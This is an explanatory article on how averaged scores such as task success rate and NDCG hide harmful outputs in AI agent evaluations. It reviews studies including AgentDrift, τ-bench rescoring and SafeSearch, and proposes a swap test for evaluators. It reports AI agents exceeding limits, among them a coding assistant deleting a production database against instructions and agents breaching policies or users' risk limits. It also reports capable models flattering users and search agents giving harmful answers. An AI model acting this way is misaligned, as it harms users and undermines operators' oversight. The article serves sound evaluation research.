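# How the choice of aggregate metric can conceal harmful outputs in agent evaluations

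## Agent evaluations, averages and the ranking scores they borrow

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses over many steps to carry out a task such as booking a flight, repairing a program or drawing up a shortlist of products. In an agent evaluation, evaluators give the agent a set of tasks, record what it does, grade the results and combine the grades into a score. They may publish dozens of figures, but people usually compare agents mainly by one of them, the headline number.

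An aggregate metric is a rule that turns many judgements into one number. The most common is an average, which can stay level or rise even when the agent does more harm. This pattern is called masking. Whether it happens depends largely on choices evaluators make before computing the average.

### Tasks, runs and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task and includes every tool call as well as the final output. Agents vary from one run to the next, so evaluators often repeat the same task several times.

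A grader, which may be code, another language model or a person, then judges each run. It may look at the transcript (the record of everything the agent did and wrote) or at the outcome (the state in which the agent left its environment). The two can differ, as when an agent reports a booking that the airline's database does not contain. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the grader is the project's own test suite. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that passed before.

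Averaging the results is the standard next move. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the mean task success rate as the dominant way to evaluate agents. Suppose there are T tasks and K runs of each, and y is 1 for a completed run and 0 for any other. Then:

task score = (sum of y over the K runs) / K

headline number = (sum of the T task scores) / T

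Rabanser and colleagues object that a harmless formatting error and a deleted file affect this number in the same way, since both are scored as y = 0. They cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Judging harm separately from utility would reveal the difference. Utility is how well a run serves the task, and harm is damage or a breach of a stated safety limit. A grader has to assess harm directly because utility does not always predict it. Anthropic's guide describes a run in which its model Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers the result better for the user. The airline might well have considered it harmful.

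### Four places where information drops out

Evaluators turn a grader's verdicts into a headline number in up to four steps. They convert each label into a gain, the gains in a list into a list score, the scores of repeated runs into a task score, and the task scores into one figure. Each step assigns the same number to different inputs, and no later calculation can separate those inputs unless the evaluator has kept the original labels.

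A gain is the number that a ranking metric credits to one item. Graders often use more categories than the gains preserve. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search engines, assessors for the 2014 Web Track graded each page on a six-point scale. The exact page the user was looking for got the top grade of 4, a page with no useful information on the topic got 0, and junk or spam got −2. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) explains that the organisers treated −2 as 0 when they computed the graded scores, so those scores did not distinguish spam from an honest page about something else.

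Agent evaluations merge different outcomes in the same way. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of Inspect's documentation, gives one label to a wrong or unusable answer and another to a missing one, which includes a detected refusal. Both labels become 0.0 by default. An agent that declined a dangerous request and an agent that tried to carry it out and failed can therefore have the same effect on the average. For safety, evaluators often most want to distinguish failure from abstention, which means refusing or taking no action.

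The conversion from items to a list score, covered under the next heading, applies when the agent returns a ranking. When there is no list, a similar step combines the checks on a single run into one result. Anthropic's guide allows a binary rule, under which every grader must pass, and a weighted rule, under which the combined score must reach a threshold. Under the weighted rule, a run could break a refund limit and still pass because it scored well on tone and speed.

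When an evaluation repeats each task, Inspect first combines the runs of each task, by default with a mean, and then combines the tasks, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. The default mean covers the score but not the metadata stored beside it, so an evaluator who records harm only as a metadata flag gets no averaged harm figure without writing a custom rule. Inspect also offers other reducers (rules for combining runs), and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows how to declare which metric and which reducer produce the headline number. That declaration is worth reading in any published result, because the mean over five runs and the chance of at least one success in five are different quantities.

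Averaging over tasks also hides which tasks an agent failed. Two agents with equal averages may fail on quite different tasks, and when averages differ, a few tasks may account for most of the difference. Similarly, Collins-Thompson and colleagues found that the best search engines barely differed from the median on many topics, and that a small number of topics produced most of the variation.

### DCG and NDCG

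The usual way to score a ranked list comes from search. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, began with two observations about a person reading search results. A highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and any document is worth less the further down it sits, because the reader is less likely to get that far. Their discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the gains in a list after shrinking each one according to its rank. In the form now common:

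DCG = sum over ranks r of (gain at rank r) × 1/log2(r + 1)

Raw DCG is hard to compare across tasks, since some tasks have many good items and others have few. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, therefore divides the DCG of the actual list by the DCG of the best possible list, so a perfect ordering gets 1.

Suppose a shopping agent recommends three space heaters, which are the only candidates. A grader has given each a gain from 0 to 3 for how well it fits the request.

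| Rank | Heater | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 2 | 1/log2(2) = 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | Q | 3 | 1/log2(3) = 0.631 | 1.893 |
| 3 | R | 1 | 1/log2(4) = 0.500 | 0.500 |

The DCG is 2.000 + 1.893 + 0.500 = 4.393. The best order would be Q, P, R, with a DCG of 3 × 1.000 + 2 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.500 = 4.762. NDCG is 4.393 / 4.762, or about 0.92.

That 0.92 depends a good deal on which version of the formula is used. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, note that the gain can be a rising function of the grade, such as 2^grade − 1, instead of the grade itself. The three heaters then have gains of 3, 7 and 1, and the same list scores 0.84. The 2002 formula leaves rank 1 undiscounted and divides every later gain by the base-2 logarithm of its rank. Since log2(2) = 1, the top two places count equally, and the list gets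 a perfect 1 despite the agent's mistake.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen tried three sets of gains (0, 1, 2, 3; 0, 1, 4, 10; and 0, 1, 10, 100) and conceded that "it is difficult to justify any particular weighting scheme". They also acknowledged that their measures treat relevance as a single dimension when it has several. The lowest gain in all three schemes is zero, so no document can subtract from the score. An older measure that they discuss had a "frustration" component that penalized irrelevant documents, which they considered a strong feature. They criticized that measure on other grounds, including its assumption that competing systems all retrieve the same documents.

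Wang and colleagues later proved that, with the logarithmic discount, NDCG over a complete ranking tends to 1 as the number of items grows, however good or bad the ranking is. They also proved that NDCG still consistently distinguishes between two substantially different ranking methods. An agent's shortlist is far too short to approach that limit, but the proof is a reason not to read an NDCG of 0.92 as "92% right".

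The other result, proved in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023), is that normalising DCG before averaging can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose the best possible DCG is 10 on one task and 1 on another. System X scores 9 and 0.5, and system Y scores 8 and 0.9. X has the higher mean DCG, 4.75 to 4.45, but Y has the higher mean NDCG, 0.85 to 0.70, because dividing by the ideal DCG gives both tasks equal weight. On a large recommendation platform, Jeunen and colleagues found that DCG tracked the results of live experiments closely over time and that NDCG did not. The choice of list score can therefore decide which system ranks higher before harm is considered, and the heater table doesn't include whether heater P is under recall as a fire risk.

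### Why research on search and recommendation bears on agents

Like search engines and recommender systems, agents increasingly rank products, documents and tools, either for a person or for their own next step, and evaluators have adopted the scores used for those older systems. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that recommend financial products over a long conversation. They scored the recommendations using NDCG with the same logarithmic discount as in the heater example. They observe that such metrics measure what an agent recommends, not whether those recommendations are safe for the user.

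Agents also read rankings. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had AI shopping agents choose from lists of products and found that moving an identical product to another position could drastically change its chance of selection, in ways that differed from model to model. A discount meant to describe a person scanning a page may therefore fit an agent poorly, even though position matters to both. Discounting by position also makes no sense for some agent actions. A bad link at rank 9 can count for less because the user may never scroll down to it, but a file that the agent deleted is lost even if the deletion came at step 9.

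Recommender research is also useful here because its researchers have argued about their own averages for twenty years. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the field's narrow focus on accuracy was misguided and had even harmed the field, because the most accurate recommendations by the standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful ones. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) gives the example of a travel site that recommends places the customer has already visited. The site predicts the customer's taste correctly, but the customer gains nothing from the recommendation.

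McNee and colleagues described their arguments as informal and proposed that researchers evaluate recommenders from the user's perspective. In the preface to the proceedings of a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, including researchers at Netflix and LinkedIn, described a general consensus that error in predicting ratings was far from enough to judge a recommender. But accuracy metrics such as NDCG still dominate in practice, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026).

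The 2006 argument applies only partly to agents. It was directed at recommendations that are accurate but useless. Those waste a place in a list, but a harmful recommendation can leave the user worse off than no recommendation at all. Evaluators who respond by measuring usefulness as well as accuracy may still not measure harm.

### Three invented agents

In an invented example, three agents, A, B and C, each attempt the same 1,000 tasks once. A grader records whether the agent completed the task and, separately, whether the run was harmful. The grader also rates the severity of each harmful run as "minor" or "severe". A minor harm might be sending an internal note to the wrong colleague, and a severe one might be losing a customer's records.

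| Agent | Completed runs | Harmful runs | Minor | Severe | Both completed and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 27 |
| B | 850 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 500 | 0 observed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The completion rates are 90%, 85% and 50%, so completion alone ranks the agents A, B, C. The columns on harm don't affect that order. If all 30 of A's harmful runs had been severe, A would still be first. Of the 30 harmful runs, 27 count in A's favour, because A finished the task while doing harm.

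A similar overlap appears in real tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customers under written company policies, and checked how each agent reached its result. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as an action against policy or an invented detail passed on to the customer. Those shares are far above A's 27 in 900, but they aren't harm rates (shares of runs labelled harmful), because the violations include ignoring a customer's stated preference or leaving a question unanswered, which many evaluators would call poor service. The judge was also one of the three models under test, GPT-5. But even if only a small share of the violations did real damage, the benchmark still counted the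 runs containing them as successes.

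## When a quality score cannot see harm

On τ-bench, runs that broke the company's policy still counted as successes because the benchmark mostly checked whether the task got done. Averages can also hide harm for other reasons, which need different fixes. If harmful outputs earn full credit, the evaluator has to change how much credit they get. If the metric already penalizes them, the evaluator may only need more runs or a separate count of harmful outputs.

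### Four conditions for masking

The simplest condition is that harmful and safe outputs earn equal gains. A ranking metric registers an item only through its gain and its position. Replacing a safe item with a harmful one at rank r therefore changes the DCG by:

change in DCG = (gain of harmful item − gain of safe item) × 1/log2(r + 1)

With equal gains, this is zero at every rank. Suppose heater P, which came first in the earlier example with a gain of 2, has been recalled as a fire risk. Replacing it with a safe heater that also has a gain of 2 leaves NDCG at 0.92. The problem is worse if the recalled heater is cheap and a grader gives it a 3 for fitting the request so well. The gains are then 3, 3 and 1, which is the best possible order, so NDCG rises from 0.92 to 1.

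Even a metric that penalizes harm will barely move if harm is rare. If 1% of runs lose all their credit, the mean falls by 0.01. Agent A completed 900 of its 1,000 runs, and the standard error of that rate (the typical error due to chance) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. The fall is about one standard error, so an evaluator could easily attribute it to chance. Comparing two versions of an agent is harder because both measurements contain chance error. For a fall of 0.01 to be twice the standard error of the difference, each version would need about 7,500 runs. A severe harm in one run per thousand moves the mean by only 0.001, so each version would need more than 700,000 runs. Counting harmful runs directly is much more informative, since a rise from none to ten in 1,000 is easy to notice, although small counts also have wide confidence intervals.

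Good results can also compensate for harmful ones. Suppose an evaluator gives Agent A credit only for runs that it completed without harm. A completed 900 of 1,000 runs, 27 of which were harmful, so it scored 0.873. After an update, it completed 930 of 1,000, 50 of which were harmful, and scored 0.880. The score rose even though the number of harmful completed runs nearly doubled and each of them got zero. Cao and colleagues object to existing agent evaluations partly because those evaluations treat all metrics as "compensable".

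The last condition is that the harm lies outside what the grader examines. τ-bench grades agents largely by comparing the final state of a database with the expected state. An agent that issues the right refund but misinforms the customer about the refund policy leaves the database in the same state as one that explains the policy correctly. Cao and colleagues rescored the runs, counting a success only if it also passed six checks on conduct and communication. This reversed the ranking of two models. Per 100 retail runs, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68 successes to 16, while Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61 to 27.

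That reversal depends on the verdicts of a language-model judge. Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had flagged, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags, depending on the model. The judge apparently raised few false alarms on these tasks, but a review of flagged runs cannot reveal the violations it missed.

An evaluator can sometimes detect such harm with a separate test. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) starts from harmless coding tasks and slightly alters each request to make it ambiguous or leave a decision to the agent. A hidden test checks for a harmful result that the user did not intend. Annotators check, among other things, that the hidden test detects that result. Because this test measures harm separately, the ordinary task score doesn't have to reflect it.

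An evaluator can run a separate test only on the records they kept. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if someone had deployed it. Most of the production failures in Bajaj's collection that involved model drift, integration or evaluation were of the second kind. An agent's misstatement to a customer also belongs to the second kind if the evaluator saved the transcript. If only the final database was saved, more careful grading cannot reveal the misstatement.

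### The AgentDrift experiment

AgentDrift (Wu and colleagues) tests whether a ranking score reflects harm in an agent's recommendations. It uses the dataset from *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the decisions of ten people. Each person answered a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk, then made a series of purchases in a simulator with ten real stocks at 2025 prices. The researchers turned these records into conversations with a financial adviser.

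Wu and colleagues replayed 23 turns of conversation for each of the ten users. At every turn the agent looked up market data and news, then returned a ranked shortlist. They ran each model through every conversation twice, once with accurate data and once with falsified data that made risky stocks look safe and safe stocks look risky, for a total of 230 turns per model in each condition.

To judge harm separately, the researchers gave every stock a fixed risk score from 1 (Procter & Gamble and Verizon) to 5 (Tesla). The limit was 2 for users who had stated a low risk tolerance and 3 for those with a moderate tolerance. Recommending a stock above the user's limit counted as a violation. Harm here means breaching a stated safety limit, since nobody lost money in the experiment.

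The main results use three measures:

utility preservation ratio = average over turns of (NDCG with falsified data / NDCG with clean data)

suitability violation rate = turns with at least one stock above the user's limit / all turns

sNDCG = NDCG with the gain of every stock above the user's limit set to 0

A utility preservation ratio of 1 suggests that falsifying the data did not change recommendation quality. The safety-adjusted ratio compares the two sessions in the same way but uses sNDCG, whose formal defects are described in "Scoring a ranked list that contains harmful items".

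| Model | Utility preservation ratio | Turns with a violation (falsified data) | Safety-adjusted ratio | Mean NDCG, clean | Mean NDCG, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.029 | 65% | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.632 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.988 | 68% | 0.515 | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.115 | 80% | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.700 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.249 | 87% | 0.570 | 0.651 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.046 | 88% | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
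| Mistral Large 3 | 1.095 | 90% | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.722 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 93% | 0.573 | 0.744 | 0.723 |

The utility preservation ratios range from 0.99 to 1.25, even though 65% to 93% of turns contained an unsuitable stock. The safety-adjusted ratios range from 0.51 to 0.74. Wu and colleagues call this pattern "evaluation blindness", a phrase Bajaj uses more broadly.

These figures come from the March 2026 version, which covers seven models. A later version, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight and reports violation rates of 65% to 99%. It uses the equal-gain condition to explain why standard NDCG does not reflect these violations: the metric scores general relevance, so risky and safe stocks score alike.

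Wu and colleagues also tried a personalized version of NDCG that blended rankings by utility and by safety, weighted according to the user's risk tolerance. This did not solve the problem, as its preservation ratios still ranged from 0.96 to 1.24.

The original dataset suggests why a utility score can include risk and still reward risky stocks. In Conv-FinRe, a stock's utility to an investor is:

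utility = recent return − λ × volatility − γ × largest recent fall

where λ and γ represent that investor's dislike of each kind of risk, estimated from past choices. The formula penalizes risk explicitly. Even so, when Wang, Han and colleagues compared models' rankings with reference rankings, the model that agreed best with the utility ranking (0.74 on a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation) agreed almost as well with a ranking by recent returns alone (0.73), and much less with the ranking by risk (0.17). They attribute the overlap to trending markets, in which stocks with strong recent returns often dominate the utility calculation. An evaluator who reads the formula and sees a penalty for risk could easily assume that the score protects cautious investors.

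AgentDrift hints that sessions with higher NDCG may even have more violations of users' limits. Across combinations of users and models, Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between NDCG and violations of the limits users stated (0.08). But when the limits were inferred from what users actually bought, the correlation was 0.44.

### How much of the result holds up

Even in the clean sessions, where the data were accurate, the agents violated the users' limits in 46% to 78% of turns, depending on the model. With falsified data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 78% to 93%, or from about 180 to 213 of 230 turns. The falsified data therefore account for about 33 of the 213 turns with a violation.

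The high starting rate is itself evidence against NDCG, though. Claude's clean score of 0.744 was the highest in the table, even though more than three quarters of its shortlists contained an unsuitable stock. That mismatch is arguably as informative as the comparison between sessions for judging whether a quality score reflects harm.

The violation rate is also a coarse measure, because one bad item makes the whole turn count as a violation and there were only ten stocks to choose from. Five of the users had a limit of 2, which only four stocks met, and the other five had a limit of 3, which six stocks met. Choosing three stocks at random would break the first limit in 97% of turns and the second in 83%, for an average of 90%. With four stocks, the average is 96%. Claude's lists averaged about three and a half stocks, so its 93% violation rate with falsified data is close to what random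 choice would give.

List length also complicates comparisons between models. Picking a single stock at random would produce a violation in only 50% of turns. Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest violation rate in the table, but this may be partly because it returned only about 1.5 stocks per turn on average.

It is also debatable whether every violation was a bad recommendation. Six of the ten users bought riskier stocks than their stated tolerance implied, and the agent learned of those choices from the replayed messages. One user with a low stated tolerance announced a Tesla purchase and explained that they were "feeling more aggressive". An agent that then suggests Tesla breaches the user's stated tolerance, but it is also responding to what the user just said.

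The utility preservation ratio can mislead for a different reason: it averages ratios computed turn by turn. Suppose NDCG is 0.9 and 0.5 on two clean turns, and 0.5 and 0.8 on the same turns with falsified data. Mean NDCG falls from 0.70 to 0.65, but the ratios of falsified to clean NDCG are 0.56 and 1.60, which average 1.08, so the decline looks like an improvement. Turns with low clean scores have a disproportionate effect because the clean score is the denominator.

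Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its ratio is exactly 1.000, yet its mean NDCG fell from 0.744 to 0.723, and it fell for eight of the ten users. The difference has a p-value of 0.020, but it is not significant after correction for the number of tests in the study. (According to the appendix, the difference reflects a slightly higher NDCG with falsified data, but the study's tables show a lower one.) The drop was about 3%, and an evaluator without the matching clean session would have had no reason to notice it.

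Dividing one mean by the other is a better summary. For the figures in the table, this gives ratios from 0.97 to 1.09, so NDCG still changed little or rose. The correction matters more for sNDCG. Qwen2.5-7B's safety-adjusted ratio of 0.712 suggests a 29% fall, but its mean sNDCG fell only 2%, from 0.278 to 0.272, possibly because a turn with a clean sNDCG of 0 has no valid ratio, so any improvement on that turn may be left out of the average. For the other six models, mean sNDCG fell by between 21% and 43%. The claim that a safety-adjusted score shows the damage therefore holds for those six models but is doubtful for Qwen2.5-7B.

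Wu and colleagues also set a strict criterion for evaluation blindness, which only four of their seven models meet. But a change in the score is not always reassuring. Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3 all have ratios above 1.09, and their mean NDCG was higher with falsified data than with clean data, even though their advice was less suitable.

The researchers acknowledge that the small set of stocks raises the clean violation rate, and they offer several replies. One weights each violation by how far the stock exceeds the user's limit, so the measure doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly. This weighted measure rose for every model. Another replaces the stated limits with limits inferred from the users' early purchases. They report that this lowers clean violation rates and makes the increases under falsified data larger. Together, these results make it unlikely that the extra violations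 are just a product of the scoring rule.

In the original data, riskier stocks tended to have higher utility, so an agent that shifted towards riskier stocks could maintain its NDCG almost automatically. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Claude with two altered sets of risk scores. In one, they reversed the link so that the riskiest stocks had the lowest utility. In the other, they shuffled the scores at random.

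| Risk scores | Utility preservation ratio | Turns with a violation, clean | Turns with a violation, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 78% | 93% |
| Link reversed | 0.954 | 89% | 92% |
| Shuffled | 0.965 | 85% | 90% |

The evidence does not fully support their conclusion that evaluation blindness persists in all three cases. When the link between risk and utility was reversed, the falsified data added violations in only about 7 of 230 turns, so there was little extra harm for NDCG to reflect. By their own ratio, NDCG still fell more than in the original experiment, as expected when risky stocks earn lower gains. The shuffle happened to leave the correlation as strong as before, so it did not test what happens when risk and utility are unrelated.

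Wu and colleagues also ran a small retail pilot with five invented shoppers and 20 products, using price tiers in place of risk scores. The ratio was 0.967, and every turn contained a violation. They describe the pilot as too small to generalize from, and recommending something too expensive is a fairly mild harm.

Standard NDCG has no term for suitability, so an unsuitable stock lowers the score only if it happens to earn a lower gain. In these conversations, unsuitable stocks mostly did not earn lower gains. This is the best-supported part of the result and the least surprising.

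### The swap test

AgentDrift changed what the agents read and then scored what they recommended, so usefulness and harm could change together. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a metric responds to harm can replace safe outputs with harmful ones in stored results and check whether the recomputed score changes, without running the agent again.

1. Pick a set of safe outputs and find or write a harmful counterpart for each, one that serves the task about equally well. For a shortlist, this might be a recalled heater at the same price. For a customer-service run, it might be the same booking with a false statement about refunds added to the transcript.
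2. Grade the new outputs from scratch, without telling the grader which ones are harmful. Copying over the old grades would guarantee that nothing changes. If the grader is a language model, grade some unchanged outputs again too, to see how much the score varies by itself.
3. Recompute the headline number with the usual code, first with a small share of outputs swapped, then with larger shares, up to all of them.
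4. Do the same with useless outputs in place of harmful ones.

The fourth step is to check the metric's general sensitivity. In Conv-FinRe, a random ordering of the stocks scores 0.73 on the dataset's utility-based NDCG, and the models score between 0.92 and 0.97. The best model beats random ordering by 0.24, so a change that looks small on a scale from 0 to 1 may be substantial. A score that falls for useless outputs but not for harmful ones measures only usefulness, and one that falls for neither is probably a poor measure of both usefulness and harm.

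Researchers already test metrics in similar ways, but usually for quality rather than harm. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) swapped the expected behaviour in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tasks in benchmarks for conversational agents, because a useful metric should fall as that share rises. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) damaged descriptions of agent workflows to varying degrees and found that the type of damage mattered a lot. A language-model judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 when steps were missing and −0.03, effectively zero, when only the step descriptions had changed. A metric that passes a swap test for leaked customer data may still fail one for dangerous advice, so an evaluator needs a separate test for each kind of harm that matters.

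The table starts from Agent A's 1,000 runs and replaces harmless completed runs with harmful completed ones.

| Runs swapped | Completion rate | Rate of completion without harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.873 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.863 |
| 50 | 0.900 | 0.823 |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.673 |

The completion rate stays the same however many runs the evaluator swaps, so either harmful and harmless runs get equal credit or the grader doesn't examine the harm. Reading a few of the grader's explanations should show which. The second metric does change, but swapping ten runs changes it no more than chance might. At a realistic rate of harm, an evaluator would do better to look at the count of harmful runs.

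Comparing each swapped run with its own original matters here. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applies this kind of paired comparison to recorded sessions and notes that some sessions score higher than others to begin with, so a damaged run from a short, simple session can outscore a sound run from a long, complex one. A metric can therefore pass the paired test and still be useless for finding harmful runs in a mixed collection using a single cut-off score.

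The test's value depends on which harmful outputs it includes. Evaluators tend to write examples of harms they have already thought of, and these may be cruder than what an agent would do, which makes them too easy for the grader to detect. Real harmful runs from earlier evaluations or incident reports are better examples, where they exist.

A swap test also shows how many good results offset one harmful result under a given metric. In the table, one swapped run lowers the rate of completion without harm by 0.001, and one additional harmless completion raises it by 0.001. Agent A can therefore lose a customer's records and recover its score by booking one more flight.

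## Whether better general scores go with less harm

If more capable agents were reliably less harmful, a higher quality score would imply a lower harm rate even if the metric ignored harm, and evaluators would not need to measure harm separately. This is plausible because many harms are mistakes, and better systems make fewer mistakes. But it is less clear why greater ability would prevent the harm an agent does by pursuing its task past a limit, or by acting on false information, as the AgentDrift agents did with falsified market data.

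Several studies report both harm and a general score for the same systems. Whether better scores go with less harm seems to depend on the kind of harm and on what raised the score.

### Medical mistakes

Some of the best evidence that capable systems do less harm comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The models gave written recommendations and did not act as agents. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on whether the benefits outweighed the harms and how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient. A model could err by recommending a dangerous action or omitting a necessary one. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%.

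The researchers also combined mild, moderate and severe errors into a safety score and compared it with scores on five existing benchmarks. The safety score correlated with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (r = 0.61), and with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers (r = 0.64). The researchers call these correlations moderate, since each leaves about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. The correlation with MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, was not significant, perhaps because most models now do very well on such tests.

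A correlation of 0.6 is fairly strong for this sort of comparison, though. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 26 chat models, found an average correlation of 0.675 between one test of general ability and another. By that standard, medical safety correlates with GPQA-Diamond and LMArena almost as strongly as tests of general ability correlate with each other.

Omissions may explain why. They made up 77% of severe errors, and the best models did better mainly because they left out fewer tests and follow-up steps. Knowing more medicine plausibly helps with that. (The share of omissions may be somewhat high. In a revised version of the study, the researchers acknowledge that their automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it.)

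Even a perfect correlation between general scores and harm would show only how models compare with one another. It would be the same if every model made twice as many severe errors, so an evaluator could not use it to determine how much harm a model does.

### Moral knowledge and conduct

Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They derived an ability score for each model from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. They set up all the safety scores so that higher meant safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models got better safety scores.

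| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Not knowing facts relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

The weapons result was almost bound to be negative, because a model that knows more biology will answer more of the questions. A weak model can therefore look safe simply because it is incapable. The result for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, is weak by the researchers' own standard. The −0.67 is probably the most informative figure. It means that more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, which weaker models' lack of knowledge doesn't explain.

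Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure ability, whereas tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without calculating the correlation, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures often turned out to be wrong. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since had time to train against flattery and jailbreaks, so these correlations may have changed sign.

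The study also gives a reason to be careful with the safety figures that developers publish. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some passages that state the answer and others that leave it open. When the passage states the answer, the test largely measures reading comprehension, and scores correlate at 0.77 with general ability. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results on these passages as a measure of safety, since they mostly repeat the information in the model's general scores.

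### One model before and after training

Models differ in size, data and safety training, so a correlation across models can't show what happens when a developer improves a particular agent. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *SafeSearch*. They let small open models search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question, then trained some of them to answer more accurately.

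The researchers measured harm with three collections of harmful requests: RRB (919 prompts), StrongREJECT (313) and WildTeaming (500). The WildTeaming prompts disguise the request, for instance as role-play. A language model judged whether each answer was safe. The researchers measured accuracy separately, on ordinary factual questions. The table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-7B, with accuracy measured on the TriviaQA quiz.

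| Version of the model | Accuracy | Unsafe answers, RRB | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Unsafe answers, WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 39.2% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| Search agent, no further training | 45.5% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Trained for accuracy (PPO) | 54.9% | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Trained for accuracy (GRPO) | 54.7% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% |
| Trained for accuracy and safety (PPO) | 54.9% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

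Adding search improved accuracy but nearly doubled the share of unsafe answers on RRB and StrongREJECT. Training for accuracy alone with PPO, an algorithm for training a model with rewards, improved accuracy again, and the share of unsafe answers rose on all three collections.

Zhan and colleagues' explanation is that searching can lead an agent to give harmful information. Asked how to track someone's location without consent, a model without search refuses, but a search agent may look up court cases about such tracking, perhaps to warn the user about the law, and then summarize the methods described in them. On RRB and StrongREJECT, unsafe answers were least common when the agent did not search and most common when it had made an unsafe query. But unsafe queries can't be the whole explanation, because blocking them only reduced the rate of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT from 36% to 31%.

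The most useful comparison for an evaluator is between the two agents that scored 54.9% on accuracy. On StrongREJECT, one gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the requests and the other to almost none, so the accuracy score gave no reason to prefer the safer agent. The improvement from safety training may be slightly overstated, because the training used prompts from WildTeaming's training set and the judge that graded the answers apparently also supplied the training reward.

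The GRPO row is evidence that training a search agent for accuracy does not always make it less safe. GRPO raised accuracy about as much as PPO did, but the GRPO-trained agent gave unsafe answers less often than the untrained one. Zhan and colleagues used a tighter constraint in the GRPO training to keep the model close to the original, which may have preserved more of its refusals.

Better agents appear safer when an evaluator compares models of different sizes, but more dangerous when the evaluator follows the 7B model through PPO training. Among the untrained Qwen search agents, accuracy on HotpotQA, a harder quiz, rose from 22.5% for the 3B model to 37.5% for the 14B model, while unsafe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 53% to 8%.

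The requests in these tests were themselves harmful, so the results mostly show how readily an agent helps with requests it should refuse. They provide little evidence about the damage an agent might do while carrying out a legitimate task.

### Breaking limits to meet a target

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent manages a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises clients, sets wages or sets prices on an online platform. Each case has a limit the agent should respect, such as a minimum wage or a cap on the share of a portfolio held in one risky asset. In some cases the user asks the agent to break the limit, and in others a manager or client presses it to. In the rest, the agent only has a target that would be easier to meet by breaking the limit.

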